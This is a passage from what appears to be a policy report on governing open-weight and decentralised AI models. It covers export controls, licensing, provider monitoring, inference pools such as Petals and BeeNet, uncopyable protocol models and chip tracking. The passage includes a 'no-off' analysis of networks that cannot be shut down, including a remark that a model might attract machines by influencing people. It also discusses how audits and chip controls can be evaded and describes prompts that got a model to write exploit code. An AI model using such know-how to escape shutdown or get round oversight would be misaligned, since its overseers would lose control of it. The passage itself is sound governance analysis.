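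A reasonable threat to consider for GLM-5.2 is a person with some technical training who wants to break into company networks. In June 2026, that person could already pay for closed models that were at least as good, but the providers might have noticed the attack and shut down the account. DeepSeek V4-Pro was already free to download and matched Claude Opus 4.5 on AISI's separate tasks. Companies had their usual defenses, such as software updates and staff who watch for intruders.

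The release of GLM-5.2 made it possible to take an attack further without a provider watching. On the cyber range, the model got well ahead of DeepSeek V4-Pro but stalled at about step 11 of 32, even though no one was defending the network. Defenders could use GLM-5.2 too, and they'd had access to equally good closed models for months. AISI's tests probably understate the model's skill somewhat, and they don't measure actual attacks. On this evidence, the release carried a modest marginal risk, mostly to poorly defended organizations.

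The marginal risk of publishing a model's weights is usually greatest on the day of release and falls as newer models appear. Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 in October 2026, so an attacker who lost access to GLM-5.2 today could use its successor. Banning GLM-5.2 now would therefore achieve almost nothing, even if it had been wrong to publish it in June.

The same reasoning can make a long series of releases look safer than it is. Suppose that each new model increases the existing risk by 5 percent, and that every developer considers 5 percent acceptable. After ten releases, the risk is

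1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

times its original level, although nobody ever approved an increase of 63 percent. OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss rested partly on the observation that other open-weight models were nearly as capable. The next developer could then include gpt-oss in the baseline. The test is still useful for comparing one release with the alternatives, but a regulator also needs a limit on the total risk. Tse and colleagues provide something closer to that with "red lines", which are outcomes a developer must avoid whatever its competitors have done.

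### Where export controls still work

Khawam argues that export controls can reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of the weights once they publish them. The most obvious chokepoint is just before publication, when one identifiable company has the only copies. American controls have so far not applied there. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule, never enforced, that covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whose weights companies were already trying to keep secret. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule did not apply to open-weight models.

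After a model's weights are published, a government can still act on the hardware that runs the model. The largest models need more hardware than most people own, so many users rent access from hosting companies. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access are often the best placed to act against misuse. A host can monitor for abuse much as a closed provider does, but only among its own customers.

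An essay in Just Security points out that controlling the publication of open models would end open access, because developers would have to check the identity of everyone who wanted a copy. The controls would also do little about misuse inside the exporting country. They would help oversight only by delaying the spread of capabilities, since a leading developer abroad could release a similar model a few months later.

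China has more influence at this chokepoint because Chinese companies produce most of the capable open-weight models. On October 16, 2026, its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly to prevent misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software by themselves. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), open-source exports would get simplified licensing, and technology that is already public would be exempt. The ministry required companies to register certain transfers immediately, before the rules were final.

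Within a week, a social media account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly (ChinaTechNews, *China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). Z.AI's GLM-5.3 weights came out at about the same time (EconoTimes, *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public*, 2026). Beijing was evidently not blocking open releases yet, but a column in The Straits Times concluded that it was making clear that it could. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) had already warned in August against reading too much into Xi Jinping's praise of openness, because Xi had called for security and control in the same speech.

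The Chinese draft covers transfers of the technology itself but exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The American directive of June, by contrast, treated access to a model on the company's own servers as an export, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls a novel use of the law. The Chinese approach makes more sense for stopping a dangerous model, since a provider can cut off a remote user but cannot take back a copy.

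### What a ban or a license would involve

In August 2025, the White House opposed restricting open weights. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) quoted Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, boasting that Washington had been debating a ban only a year before. By summer 2026, some administration officials were suggesting restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for the alleged copying of American models through distillation. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* describes the industry campaign that followed.

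Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on publishing model weights would look like and whether a government could implement it. Part of the answer follows from how weights spread. A government could order companies in its own country not to publish, because it knows who they are. It could also order large websites not to host the files and forbid businesses from using them. Stopping determined individuals from copying files from abroad would require far more intrusive surveillance, and even that would not find the copies people already have. A ban would therefore affect law-abiding companies and researchers most and be least effective against criminals and foreign governments.

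Most proposals stop well short of a ban. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, would require safety tests of every model, wherever it comes from. Tech Policy Press rejects a ban but argues that open-weight developers should not be exempt from the duty to reduce foreseeable risks. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, would tie a model's degree of openness to how safe its developer can show it to be. *Responsibility follows control* accepts that a government might have to block a release, but only if product safeguards and rules on use could not prevent a serious danger in time.

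That last standard puts a heavy burden on the regulator, because the developer may have published a model before there is extraordinary evidence that it is dangerous. A rule requiring a worst-case test like OpenAI's before every frontier release would produce the evidence earlier, without presuming that the model should be withheld.

If a government can refuse permission after such a test, the test has become a license. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) finds precedents in the certification of aircraft, the staged approval of medicines and the rules for nuclear plants. In the United States, however, a developer could argue that weights are speech, so the First Amendment protects their publication. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* concludes that the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. The two might differ because, as Rozenshtein (2024) explains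 in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, people use source code to express ideas to one another, whereas weights mainly instruct a machine. Another Lawfare article takes the opposite view, that language models have a strong claim to be "pure speech" because of what they are made of and how they are made.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open but recommends that any licensing regime include First Amendment protections. Including them is sensible for oversight, because a court might otherwise strike down the whole system just when a regulator first needed it. American courts generally accept a licensing scheme for speech only if it has clear criteria, short deadlines and quick access to a judge. A short deadline could make it hard for a regulator to complete difficult tests,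 but a developer could do most of them during training. Clear criteria would also make it harder for officials to use a license against a company they disliked.

### Sovereignty and safer open models

Governments that cannot afford to train a leading model have much to lose from such restrictions. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China that includes 50 language model projects. Of the 40 that disclosed how they were building their models, 19 started from an existing open-weight model, 17 started from scratch, and 4 did both. Thus 23 of the 40 depended on weights that somebody else had published.

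The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, saw Beijing's October draft as a possible shift away from China's long support for openness. Its *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (2026) examines what that shift would mean for AI sovereignty, a country's ability to run AI on its own terms. A country that has downloaded a model can keep it whatever Beijing or Washington decides, but it has no right to the next version. With a lag of only a few months, an old copy would soon be far behind. The Centre for Future Generations similarly warns that Europe could replace one dependency with another if it uses Chinese models uncritically.

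A government that runs its own copy of a published model can test it and set rules for its use in public services without asking a foreign company. But neither the government nor the original developer can control what people elsewhere do with their copies, and every new holder might misuse the model.

Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States should build better open models rather than ban them. He expects people to use Chinese open models in any case, because they are cheap and users can adapt them and run them privately. He thinks American developers are in a better position to invent safeguards that users can't easily remove, because they have safety researchers and an estimated 75 percent of the world's computing capacity. They could then share the methods with China, as the United States once shared nuclear safety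 technology with the Soviet Union. Hedlin also thinks the two governments would find it easier to agree on safety standards if both had leading open models to regulate.

He proposes that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models meet set standards for performance and safety, with payment only on delivery. Federal agencies would also favor secure American open models when they need to adapt and host a model themselves. Closed developers could sell open-weight companies the right to train on their models' outputs.

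The payment scheme could help oversight a great deal if the safety standard required models to resist retraining by an independent team. Developers would then have a reason to solve a problem that refusal training has not. But the *Deep Ignorance* results show that the best available safeguards have withstood only fairly small attacks, so the government might wait years before anyone earned the money honestly. Selling distillation rights carries a more immediate risk because it would help open-weight developers copy the abilities of the best closed models sooner, shortening the few months that defenders now have to prepare.

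## Running and stopping models that no single provider hosts

Once a model's weights are public, anyone who wants to watch or limit its use needs access to the computers that run it. Those computers may belong to the developer, a cloud company, the user or a group of strangers. Their ownership determines who can see the requests and who can switch the model off.

### What a provider can see and do

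A company that runs a model on its own servers handles every request, so it can limit who uses the model and screen each request before the model answers. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills, only to a limited group of cyber defenders and makers of critical software. In June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with classifiers (separate AI systems) that look for risky requests. If a request seems to involve hacking, biology, chemistry or an attempt to copy the model through distillation, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic gave selected partners the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted, as Claude Mythos 5.

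This screening is deliberately crude. It diverts most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, and it triggers in less than 5 percent of sessions. Suppose the figure were exactly 5 percent and one session in 10,000 were malicious. Even if the classifiers caught every malicious session, 499 of every 500 sessions they interrupted would be innocent.

A provider can also correct its safeguards after launch. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a US order of June 12, which followed a report by researchers at Amazon. The researchers had used prompts to get Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Within three weeks, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocks this technique in over 99 percent of cases, and it applied to every user as soon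 as the model came back. The classifier also interrupts ordinary programming more often. Anthropic says every other model it tested could write the same code, including several older and weaker ones. If so, the order removed two models from the market because of a capability that other models still offered.

Providers can link a user's requests over weeks and ban the account. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analyzed 832 accounts the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 had used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, and 54 had used it to move deeper into a network they had already entered. The share that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the next six. The sample includes only accounts that Anthropic had caught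 and knew enough about to study, so the rise may not mean that users became more dangerous.

Of these users, the least skilled used about 16 hacking techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so the number of techniques was a poor indicator of how dangerous a user was. More dangerous users stood out because they had built software that let the model carry out successive stages of an attack with little human help. A provider is more likely to notice this from a long series of requests than from a single request.

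Monitoring still misses a lot of misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One was a Russian espionage campaign against more than 20 organizations, in which AI agents rebuilt the malware whenever a security product recognized it. By the time Anthropic disrupted the campaign, the spies had used AI to extract and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. In another case, criminals used a company's stolen AI access key for about three weeks to attack other organizations, and banning accounts is less effective against attackers who use someone else's.

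Keeping the records needed for this kind of detection reduces privacy. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including that of business customers. It says it logs every time an employee looks at the data, doesn't train on it, and deletes almost all of it after the 30 days. A law firm or hospital may still not want a copy of its conversations on another company's servers, which is a legitimate reason to run a model somewhere else.

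### Three other places to run a model

Someone who has downloaded a model can run it on a rented server, their own machine, or a pool of strangers' machines.

| Where the model runs | Who can read the requests | Who can cut off the user |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's servers | The developer | The developer |
| A rented server | Usually only the user | The cloud company |
| The user's own machine | Only the user | Nobody, short of seizing the machine |
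| A pool of strangers' machines | Possibly the machines' owners | An operator, if the pool has one |

A cloud company that rents out chips knows who pays for them and how many the customer uses, but it doesn't need to read the requests sent to the model. It could end the rental if an authority asked. On a private machine, there is no account to ban and no log that anyone else can inspect.

Memory is the main obstacle to running a large model privately, because the computer has to store all the weights. The amount in gigabytes is the number of weights in billions, times the bits per weight, divided by eight. Developers often publish weights at 16 bits each, but users can round them to 4 bits with a modest loss of quality. For a model with 72 billion weights, this gives

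72 × 4 ÷ 8 = 36 GB

and for one with a trillion weights,

1,000 × 4 ÷ 8 = 500 GB

A good gaming graphics card has 24 GB of memory. Two can hold the smaller model, with some room left for the text it is processing. The larger model would need 21 of these cards, or seven data-center chips with 80 GB each.

Users who are willing to wait can manage with less hardware. A method called offloading keeps the weights in the computer's ordinary memory and moves them to the graphics card a few layers at a time. In *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023) measured 0.139 tokens per second for the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model using this method. At that speed, a 500-token answer would take about an hour, which is too slow for conversation but acceptable for a few questions that the user wants nobody to see.

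Newer designs make offloading much faster for private use, because many large models use only some of their weights for each token. Marin, for example, has 535 billion weights but uses 23 billion at a time. At 4 bits, the computer would still have to store about 268 GB, but it would move only 11.5 GB per token. At 31.5 GB per second, the best case Borzunov and colleagues assume, this would take 0.37 seconds. The 500-token answer would then take about three minutes, compared with over an hour if all the weights had to be moved for every token.

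### One copy or thousands

Running a single private copy of a small model takes at most a few thousand dollars' worth of ordinary hardware, and regulators are unlikely to notice it. Running a model for thousands of users, or as thousands of agents, takes much more hardware. Kryś and colleagues argue that publishing weights does not by itself spread a capability on a large scale, because large-scale use still requires specialized chips that most people cannot afford and that are usually in centralized clusters. Governments can intervene at those clusters.

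Conversations can share one copy of the model's weights, but each needs its own working memory. Borzunov and colleagues put this at 9.6 GB for a 2,048-token conversation with a model the size of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. A thousand such conversations at once would need 9,600 GB, the full memory of 120 data-center chips with 80 GB each. Newer models need less memory per token, but agents work with much longer texts.

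For small models, the limit is already weak. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, consider a consumer card that produces 100 tokens per second for one user and up to 1,600 in total across many. If each card reached the higher rate, about 32 cards could run a thousand agents that each wrote 50 tokens per second. The cards would draw about 11 kilowatts, which is more than most homes can spare but which a small workshop could easily supply. The limit will weaken further if small models keep catching up with older large ones, as models with 8 billion weights did with GPT-4. A model of that size needs only 4 GB at 4 bits per weight.

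Some crimes also don't require running many copies of a model at once. At the price AISI paid to run DeepSeek V4-Pro on its cyber range, an attacker could afford hundreds of attempts in a row. The need for data-center hardware hardly hinders an attacker with a single target, though it does hinder a fraud scheme that uses a large model to talk to a million people.

### Pools, from Petals to BeeNet

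Pooling computers could in principle give people without a data center enough memory to run a large model. Petals, an early example by Borzunov and colleagues, splits the layers of a published model among volunteers' machines, as pipeline training does. The user's computer picks the fastest chain of machines that covers every layer, and data has to travel the whole chain for each token.

In a test on 14 servers in Europe and North America, Petals ran BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, at 0.83 tokens per second, or ten minutes for a 500-token answer. Three data-center chips in one machine ran it at 2.46 tokens per second. Llama 2 ran at up to 2.3 tokens per second in a test with three cheaper chips, and Long cites up to six for a model of that size. Delay mattered much more than bandwidth. When ten users shared ten machines, cutting the bandwidth to a tenth lowered each user's speed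 only from 1.17 to 1.05 tokens per second, but increasing the round-trip delay from under 5 milliseconds to 100 lowered it to 0.34.

Petals also keeps working when machines disappear. The user's computer saves everything it has sent to each machine, so a replacement can catch up without restarting the answer. In a test with a smaller model, Borzunov and colleagues made one transmission in 100 fail. Ordinary software that started over after each failure took more than an hour to generate 1,024 tokens. Their method generated 2.17 tokens per second, about a fifth of its speed without failures. Anyone trying to stop such a pool by disconnecting one machine at a time would only slow it down.

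Later systems are faster, but they were tested under easier conditions. *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) plans the chains more carefully, using as few machines as possible and keeping each chain within one region. On five RTX 5090 and two RTX 4090 gaming cards, it handled up to 3.6 times as many requests as an earlier system, and 1.58 times as many on average. But the cards were in data centers, with an average delay of only 10 milliseconds between machines. The model, Qwen3-32B, would take up just 16 GB at 4 bits, so a user could run it on a single card without relying on strangers' machines.

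Other developers are working on the same problem. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) mentions exo, software that runs models across different kinds of consumer devices. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* describes a design that sends a whole passage through the chain at once instead of one token at a time, which would avoid most of the delay. Its developers served a model with the dimensions of a 75.8-billion-weight model from three sites over the public internet, but they used data-center chips, and the models that had learned to write text were much smaller.

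BeeNet, Lin and Zhang's working network, pays the owners of the machines. Each machine runs a complete model small enough for one graphics card, so the model isn't split across a chain of machines. The customer pays $0.08 per million tokens, of which the owner gets 70 percent, or $0.056. If the card serves one customer at a time, electricity costs $0.078 per million tokens and the owner loses money. If it handles enough requests at once to produce 1,600 tokens per second, electricity costs half a cent. Owners therefore need somebody to collect requests and keep their cards busy, and in BeeNet a single operator does this. The operator also checks the work and pays the owners, so a government could stop the official service with an order to one company.

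Lin and Zhang want to hand these powers over in stages, until the network would keep running if any one operator left. They say BeeNet is at the first stage, where outsiders can supply machines, but the evidence even for that is thin. All 32 of their test requests succeeded, but every answer came from a cluster with the same label, so the test doesn't show that the machines had independent owners.

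Pools are also worse for privacy than a machine at home. The people who own BeeNet's machines can read the requests they receive, so the network sends them only requests that customers have agreed to expose. Borzunov and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in Petals. A customer could lose privacy without society gaining any oversight, since a stranger who sees a few requests has no duty to look for an attack in progress and lacks the records to recognize one. The operator checks whether a machine ran the right model, not what the customer wanted it for.

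### Why a paid network is hard to stop

Long considers the no-off problem the most serious long-term risk of the networks he advocates. A few people can stop a model in a company's data center by cutting the power, but a model that runs on many people's machines continues for as long as enough of those machines stay online to hold all its layers. It would stop only if nearly all the owners left at about the same time and nobody replaced them.

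A simple calculation shows how much difference spare copies make. Suppose a model has S groups of layers, called stages, and R participants hold each one. If every participant leaves independently with probability q, the chance that at least one holder of every stage remains is

(1 − qᴿ)ˢ

With ten stages and ten holders of each, the network has 100 participants. If each participant has a 50 percent chance of leaving, the model has a 99 percent chance of continuing to run. That falls to 32 percent if each has an 80 percent chance of leaving, and to about 1 percent if each has a 90 percent chance. A network like Petals would be more likely to keep running, because the remaining machines can download and run the missing layers.

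Payments make participants less likely to leave. Suppose the 100 participants share $100,000 a day, so each earns $1,000. If half leave because they are concerned about the model and the rest can still meet demand, those who stay earn $2,000 each. Each departure makes it more profitable to stay or to join. Long adds that a capable model might be able to influence people and so attract new machines, even if it had no awareness or goals.

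The no-off problem, in which nobody can shut a model down, has not yet occurred with a dangerous model on any existing network. Petals relied on volunteers, who lose no income by leaving, and BeeNet has an operator. The problem is a prediction about networks that would have a valuable model, paid participants and no operator, and its severity depends on whether anyone manages to build one.

### Models that no participant can copy

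Long's network could pay its participants only if they couldn't take the model and run it more cheaply elsewhere. He therefore proposed "protocol models", which would work only inside the network. People would earn transferable rights to use the model by helping to train it. Obtaining a usable copy would take at least as much computing power as training one from scratch. Participants could change the model only under rules they had agreed on, so no single person could remove its safeguards.

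*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) supplies the technical design that Long did not give in 2024. Each participant holds only one stage of the model, but a thief could leave and rejoin under new names until they had collected every stage. To prevent this, the network keeps changing the weights in ways that cancel out between neighboring stages.

The real system uses large tables of random numbers, called matrices, but single numbers can illustrate the idea. Suppose one stage multiplies its input by 6 and the next by 2, so together they multiply by 12. The network picks a random number, say 3, then multiplies the first stage by it and divides the second by it. The stages now multiply by 18 and 2/3, which still makes 12. Later it picks 5, and they become 90 and 2/15, which again makes 12. But a thief who took the first stage before that change and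 the second stage after it has 18 and 2/15, which makes 2.4 instead of 12.

Long and colleagues tested this on models with 0.5 and 1 billion weights. After 10,000 changes, the models predicted text practically as well as before, as long as each machine kept a more precise copy of its weights on disk. Making one change every 30 seconds slowed the model by about 3 percent and used 10 percent more memory. At that rate, 10,000 changes cover only three and a half days of service, but the errors did not appear to build up.

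When the researchers combined layers from different times, the resulting model performed about as badly as an untrained one. Repairing it with further training took at least 60 percent of the computing power needed to train an equally good model from scratch. That is a strong deterrent, but it falls short of Long's original requirement that copying should take more computing power than starting over. The experiments were also simulations on a single machine, without real participants or network faults.

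The protection assumes that most participants are honest and that an attacker has only a small share of the machines. It also weakens as the network adds spare copies of each stage, which make the network harder to stop but the model easier to steal. In the network of 100 machines, an attacker with 3 percent of them has three, which cannot cover ten stages at once. If the network grew to 1,000 machines with the same ten stages, an attacker with the same share would have 30, and random assignment would give them at least one machine in every stage more than 60 percent of the time. The designers could divide the model into more stages, but then each token would pass through more machines.

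An authority could stop an uncopyable model by taking all ten holders of one stage offline, because nobody else would have those layers. The model would not run again until one of them returned. The authority would have to reach only ten of the 100 participants, but all ten would have to hold the same stage, and the network is designed not to reveal which stage a machine holds.

Unlike with a published model, outsiders could not examine the weights. Long and colleagues admit that their method prevents safety evaluations that need the weights, and that it could help people run harmful AI services without fear of a takedown. They suggest that a diverse group of participants jointly monitor the model's behavior and publish measurements. Outsiders could still test the model by asking it questions, as they can with a closed model, but there might be no company to give them early access or act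 on their findings.

### Checking work and halting a run

Long sees one emergency measure against a training run that participants refuse to stop. Outsiders could repeatedly join and submit false updates until the training failed. This would be expensive, but a government might consider it worth the money. It could work only if the network checked just a small sample of contributions, so better verification would make a run harder for outsiders to stop. If every contribution came with a nearly perfect proof of correctness that took little computation, the network would reject the false updates. Long thinks that only physical measures, such as cutting communication lines, might then remain.

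Lin and Zhang's payment scheme shows how large the gap can be when a network relies on samples. It concerns answers from a finished model, but the logic is similar. The network holds back a worker's pay for a week and keeps all of it if an audit exposes cheating. Cheating does not pay as long as

p × d × E ≥ g

where p is the chance of an audit, d the chance that an audit exposes the cheat, E the pay held back and g the gain from cheating once. A worker who does 2,000 jobs a day has 14,000 jobs' pay at stake and gains at most one job's pay by cheating. If audits expose 90 percent of cheats, it is enough to check one job in 12,600. Lin and Zhang double this for safety, which means about one audit every three days.

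This deters people who want to make money, but a saboteur willing to lose a week's pay could deliver about 7,000 false answers, on average, before an audit caught them. They could then return under a new name, although the scheme checks newcomers much more often. An authority could disrupt a dangerous service this way, but so could a criminal or a competitor, and the network has no way to block them while letting the authority through.

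Networks will therefore keep trying to close the gap, but they cannot close it completely yet, partly because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, which can make an honest worker appear to be cheating. Lin and Zhang calculate that audits must wrongly accuse in no more than 0.9 percent of cases if an honest worker is to lose at most 1 percent of their income to false accusations. Covenant-72B's validator already rejected many useless updates without exact proofs, so sabotaging a training run may become difficult well before verification is perfect.

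### What exists, and how it compares with a published model

The parts of a network without an off switch are at very different stages of development:

| Part | State of development |
|---|---|
| Running one large model on many people's machines | Built; Petals did this by 2023 |
| Paying outsiders for inference | Operating in BeeNet, under one operator |
| Preventing participants from copying the model | Simulated on one machine, with up to 1 billion weights |
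| Rights to use a model, earned by training it | Proposed |
| Collective rules for changing a model | Proposed |
| Cheap, nearly perfect proof of training work | Does not exist for the largest models |

A protocol model would not be uniquely hard to stop, since nobody can recall the copies of a published model. But unlike participants in a protocol model, the owners of those copies each have to find their own hardware, and they have no shared income that rewards them for keeping one another's copies running.

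If the protection held, a protocol model would be a single service with no private copies. If the participants agreed in advance on a rule for shutting it down, one decision could end its use everywhere, which is impossible with published weights. They would have to adopt that rule against their own financial interest, preferably before the model became valuable. Without it, the collective control that prevents any one person from removing a safeguard could also block an urgently needed addition.

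## Oversight that still works when computing is dispersed

A shutdown rule that a network adopts in advance would let people stop a model even when there is no data center to unplug. Most other kinds of oversight that work with dispersed computers rely on something that remains concentrated. A handful of factories make the chips, cloud companies own many of the computers for rent, and a large project still has staff and a bank account. These kinds of oversight differ in which of the four jobs they do and whom they bind, and a few still need large sites to work.

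### Tracing chips after sale

Covenant-72B's unknown participants bought or rented their chips from someone, which leaves investigators a trail. A chip registry would preserve that trail by giving every advanced chip a unique number and recording each change of owner. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories made chips in the most advanced size classes, so officials could register chips at the factory, no matter how widely buyers later dispersed them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates a registry as near-term, meaning it needs engineering but no fundamental research.

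In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress says the US export control bureau has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If each was as powerful as an H100, they would amount to nearly 3 percent of the AI computing power operating worldwide at the end of 2025. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and trade data to trace some of the routes, which include purchases by universities and transshipment through Southeast Asia.

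A registry records where a chip should be, and location checks could show whether it is there. In the most promising method, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures the round-trip time. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip in Shenzhen would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, about 2,600 km away. If the answer arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 500 km of the server. A slow answer doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because a busy network can also cause the delay.

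*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank IAPS, finds that software-based location verification is feasible and fairly cheap, and more useful alongside a central registry. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* reports that engineers have already demonstrated the method on H100s. In March 2026, the chip industry's trade association called tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored a bill to require tracking, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it. Nvidia has not confirmed this, and Foster has nothing in writing.

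Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who with two colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared five ways to check a chip's location. Only timed signals and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough. They also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. Feldgoise still recommends inspections as a supplement, partly because the signals have serious limitations.

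Inspectors don't need to look at every chip. If a company has secretly passed on 10 percent of its 5,000 chips, checking 44 registered numbers at random gives

1 − 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.99

or a 99 percent chance of finding at least one missing. This works only if the company cannot prepare. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill Foster co-sponsored mentions "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice.

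Lawmakers are trying to attach that bill to the annual defense bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported on December 3 that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee supported the effort. The version that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. Permitted mechanisms include inspections and timed signals. The requirement would cover chips exported to or transferred within foreign countries, so it would not help officials find an American who joined a training network with chips bought at home.

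The main security objection to a tracking system is that attackers could target it. The chip's secret keys sit in a protected area designed to keep out compromised software. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) warns that connecting this area to a worldwide network of 39 to 500 servers would give hackers a new way in. Attackers could also flood the servers with traffic or delay the signals. Delays can cause false alarms, but they cannot make a distant chip look close.

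Someone holding the chip might fake its location by extracting its key and answering location checks from a computer in Singapore. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognizing each chip by small physical differences instead of a key. They identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests.

Some opponents fear that tracking would let a government disable chips remotely. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. But the passage it quotes only rules out reading the act as requiring one. In response to privacy concerns, the Fund says that companies, not the government, would determine where their chips are.

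Location checks help detect smuggling, but even if they worked perfectly, somebody would still have to find out what lawfully owned chips are doing. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

### Meters and switches inside the chip

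Devices built into a chip would work wherever the chip was. In one design, thousands of small security circuits each control an essential part of the chip. Each circuit has a usage allowance that falls as the chip runs. When the allowance runs out, the circuit blocks its part, and the chip stops calculating properly until the owner obtains a new license, signed with a key that only the licensing authority holds. Ten thousand such circuits, at 40,000 transistors each, would take up 0.5 percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

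Suppose a license allowed 10²¹ operations. An H100 running at 40 percent of peak speed would use it up in about 29 days. A training run of 10²⁵ operations would need 10,000 licenses, whether the chips were in one data center or spread across a thousand homes. But the authority would not know that the licenses were for a single run unless applicants had to name the project.

Another design puts a second processor inside a sealed case, where it checks everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. If someone opens the case, the processor erases its secrets. The sealed case is easier to protect than thousands of exposed circuits, but nobody has measured how much the checking would slow the chip down. The cheapest option would adapt counters that H100s already have, but those counters were built for debugging and offer little protection against an owner who wants to falsify them.

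*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* supplies the readiness ratings below. The last column considers what would happen if a developer scattered its chips.

| Instrument | Main job | Readiness | With scattered chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade records | Detecting | Usable now | Still useful |
| Power monitoring | Detecting | Usable now, roughly | Misses small sites |
| Physical inspection | Detecting | Usable now | Needs many more visits |
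| Chip registry | Detecting | Near-term | Still useful |
| Location checks by software | Detecting | Near-term | Still useful |
| On-chip counters | Detecting | Needs research | Still useful |
| On-chip off-switches | Stopping | Needs research | Still useful |
| Limits on links between chips | Restricting | Speculative | Lose much of their effect |
| Shared approval of training runs | Restricting | Speculative | Useful if the chips enforce it |

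Dispersed training can get around a hardware rule that limits how fast chips communicate. One proposal, meant to prevent large clusters, would restrict each chip to less than 1 gigabyte (8 gigabits) per second when it communicates outside an approved group. Google's run across four regions used links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, so the limit would hardly affect such methods.

On-chip devices can be useful even if they can be broken. A company avoiding a fee will mostly try software tricks, which secure startup and signed software can block. A state laboratory could open a chip and alter its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips would be implausibly expensive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* therefore recommends devices that leave evidence of tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do. It treats a backdoor inserted at the factory as a more serious threat, because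 one attack could affect every chip made there.

The political objection is harder to answer because whoever could switch off chips in other countries would have enormous power over those countries, and chip importers have little reason to accept that. Designers have proposed requiring a majority of several governments to approve each license, but nobody has worked out the details. A remote off-switch also gives advocates of distributed trust another reason to worry. Counters and location checks are easier to defend because they give officials information without letting them disable chips.

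All of these instruments depend on chipmaking staying concentrated. China is investing heavily in its own factories, and on-chip counters could not be widespread before late 2031. By then, the United States and its allies may no longer be able to require them. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that people will get around any single point of control and recommends layers of governance instead.

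### Asking who rents the computers

Many developers rent chips, so cloud companies could check new customers much as banks do. They would verify who a customer is, who ultimately owns the company and what it wants the chips for. They could also add up each customer's chip-hours and warn a regulator when the total approached a legal threshold. None of this requires reading the customer's code or data. These measures would help detect dangerous uses of the chips and, because a provider can close an account, help restrict or stop them.

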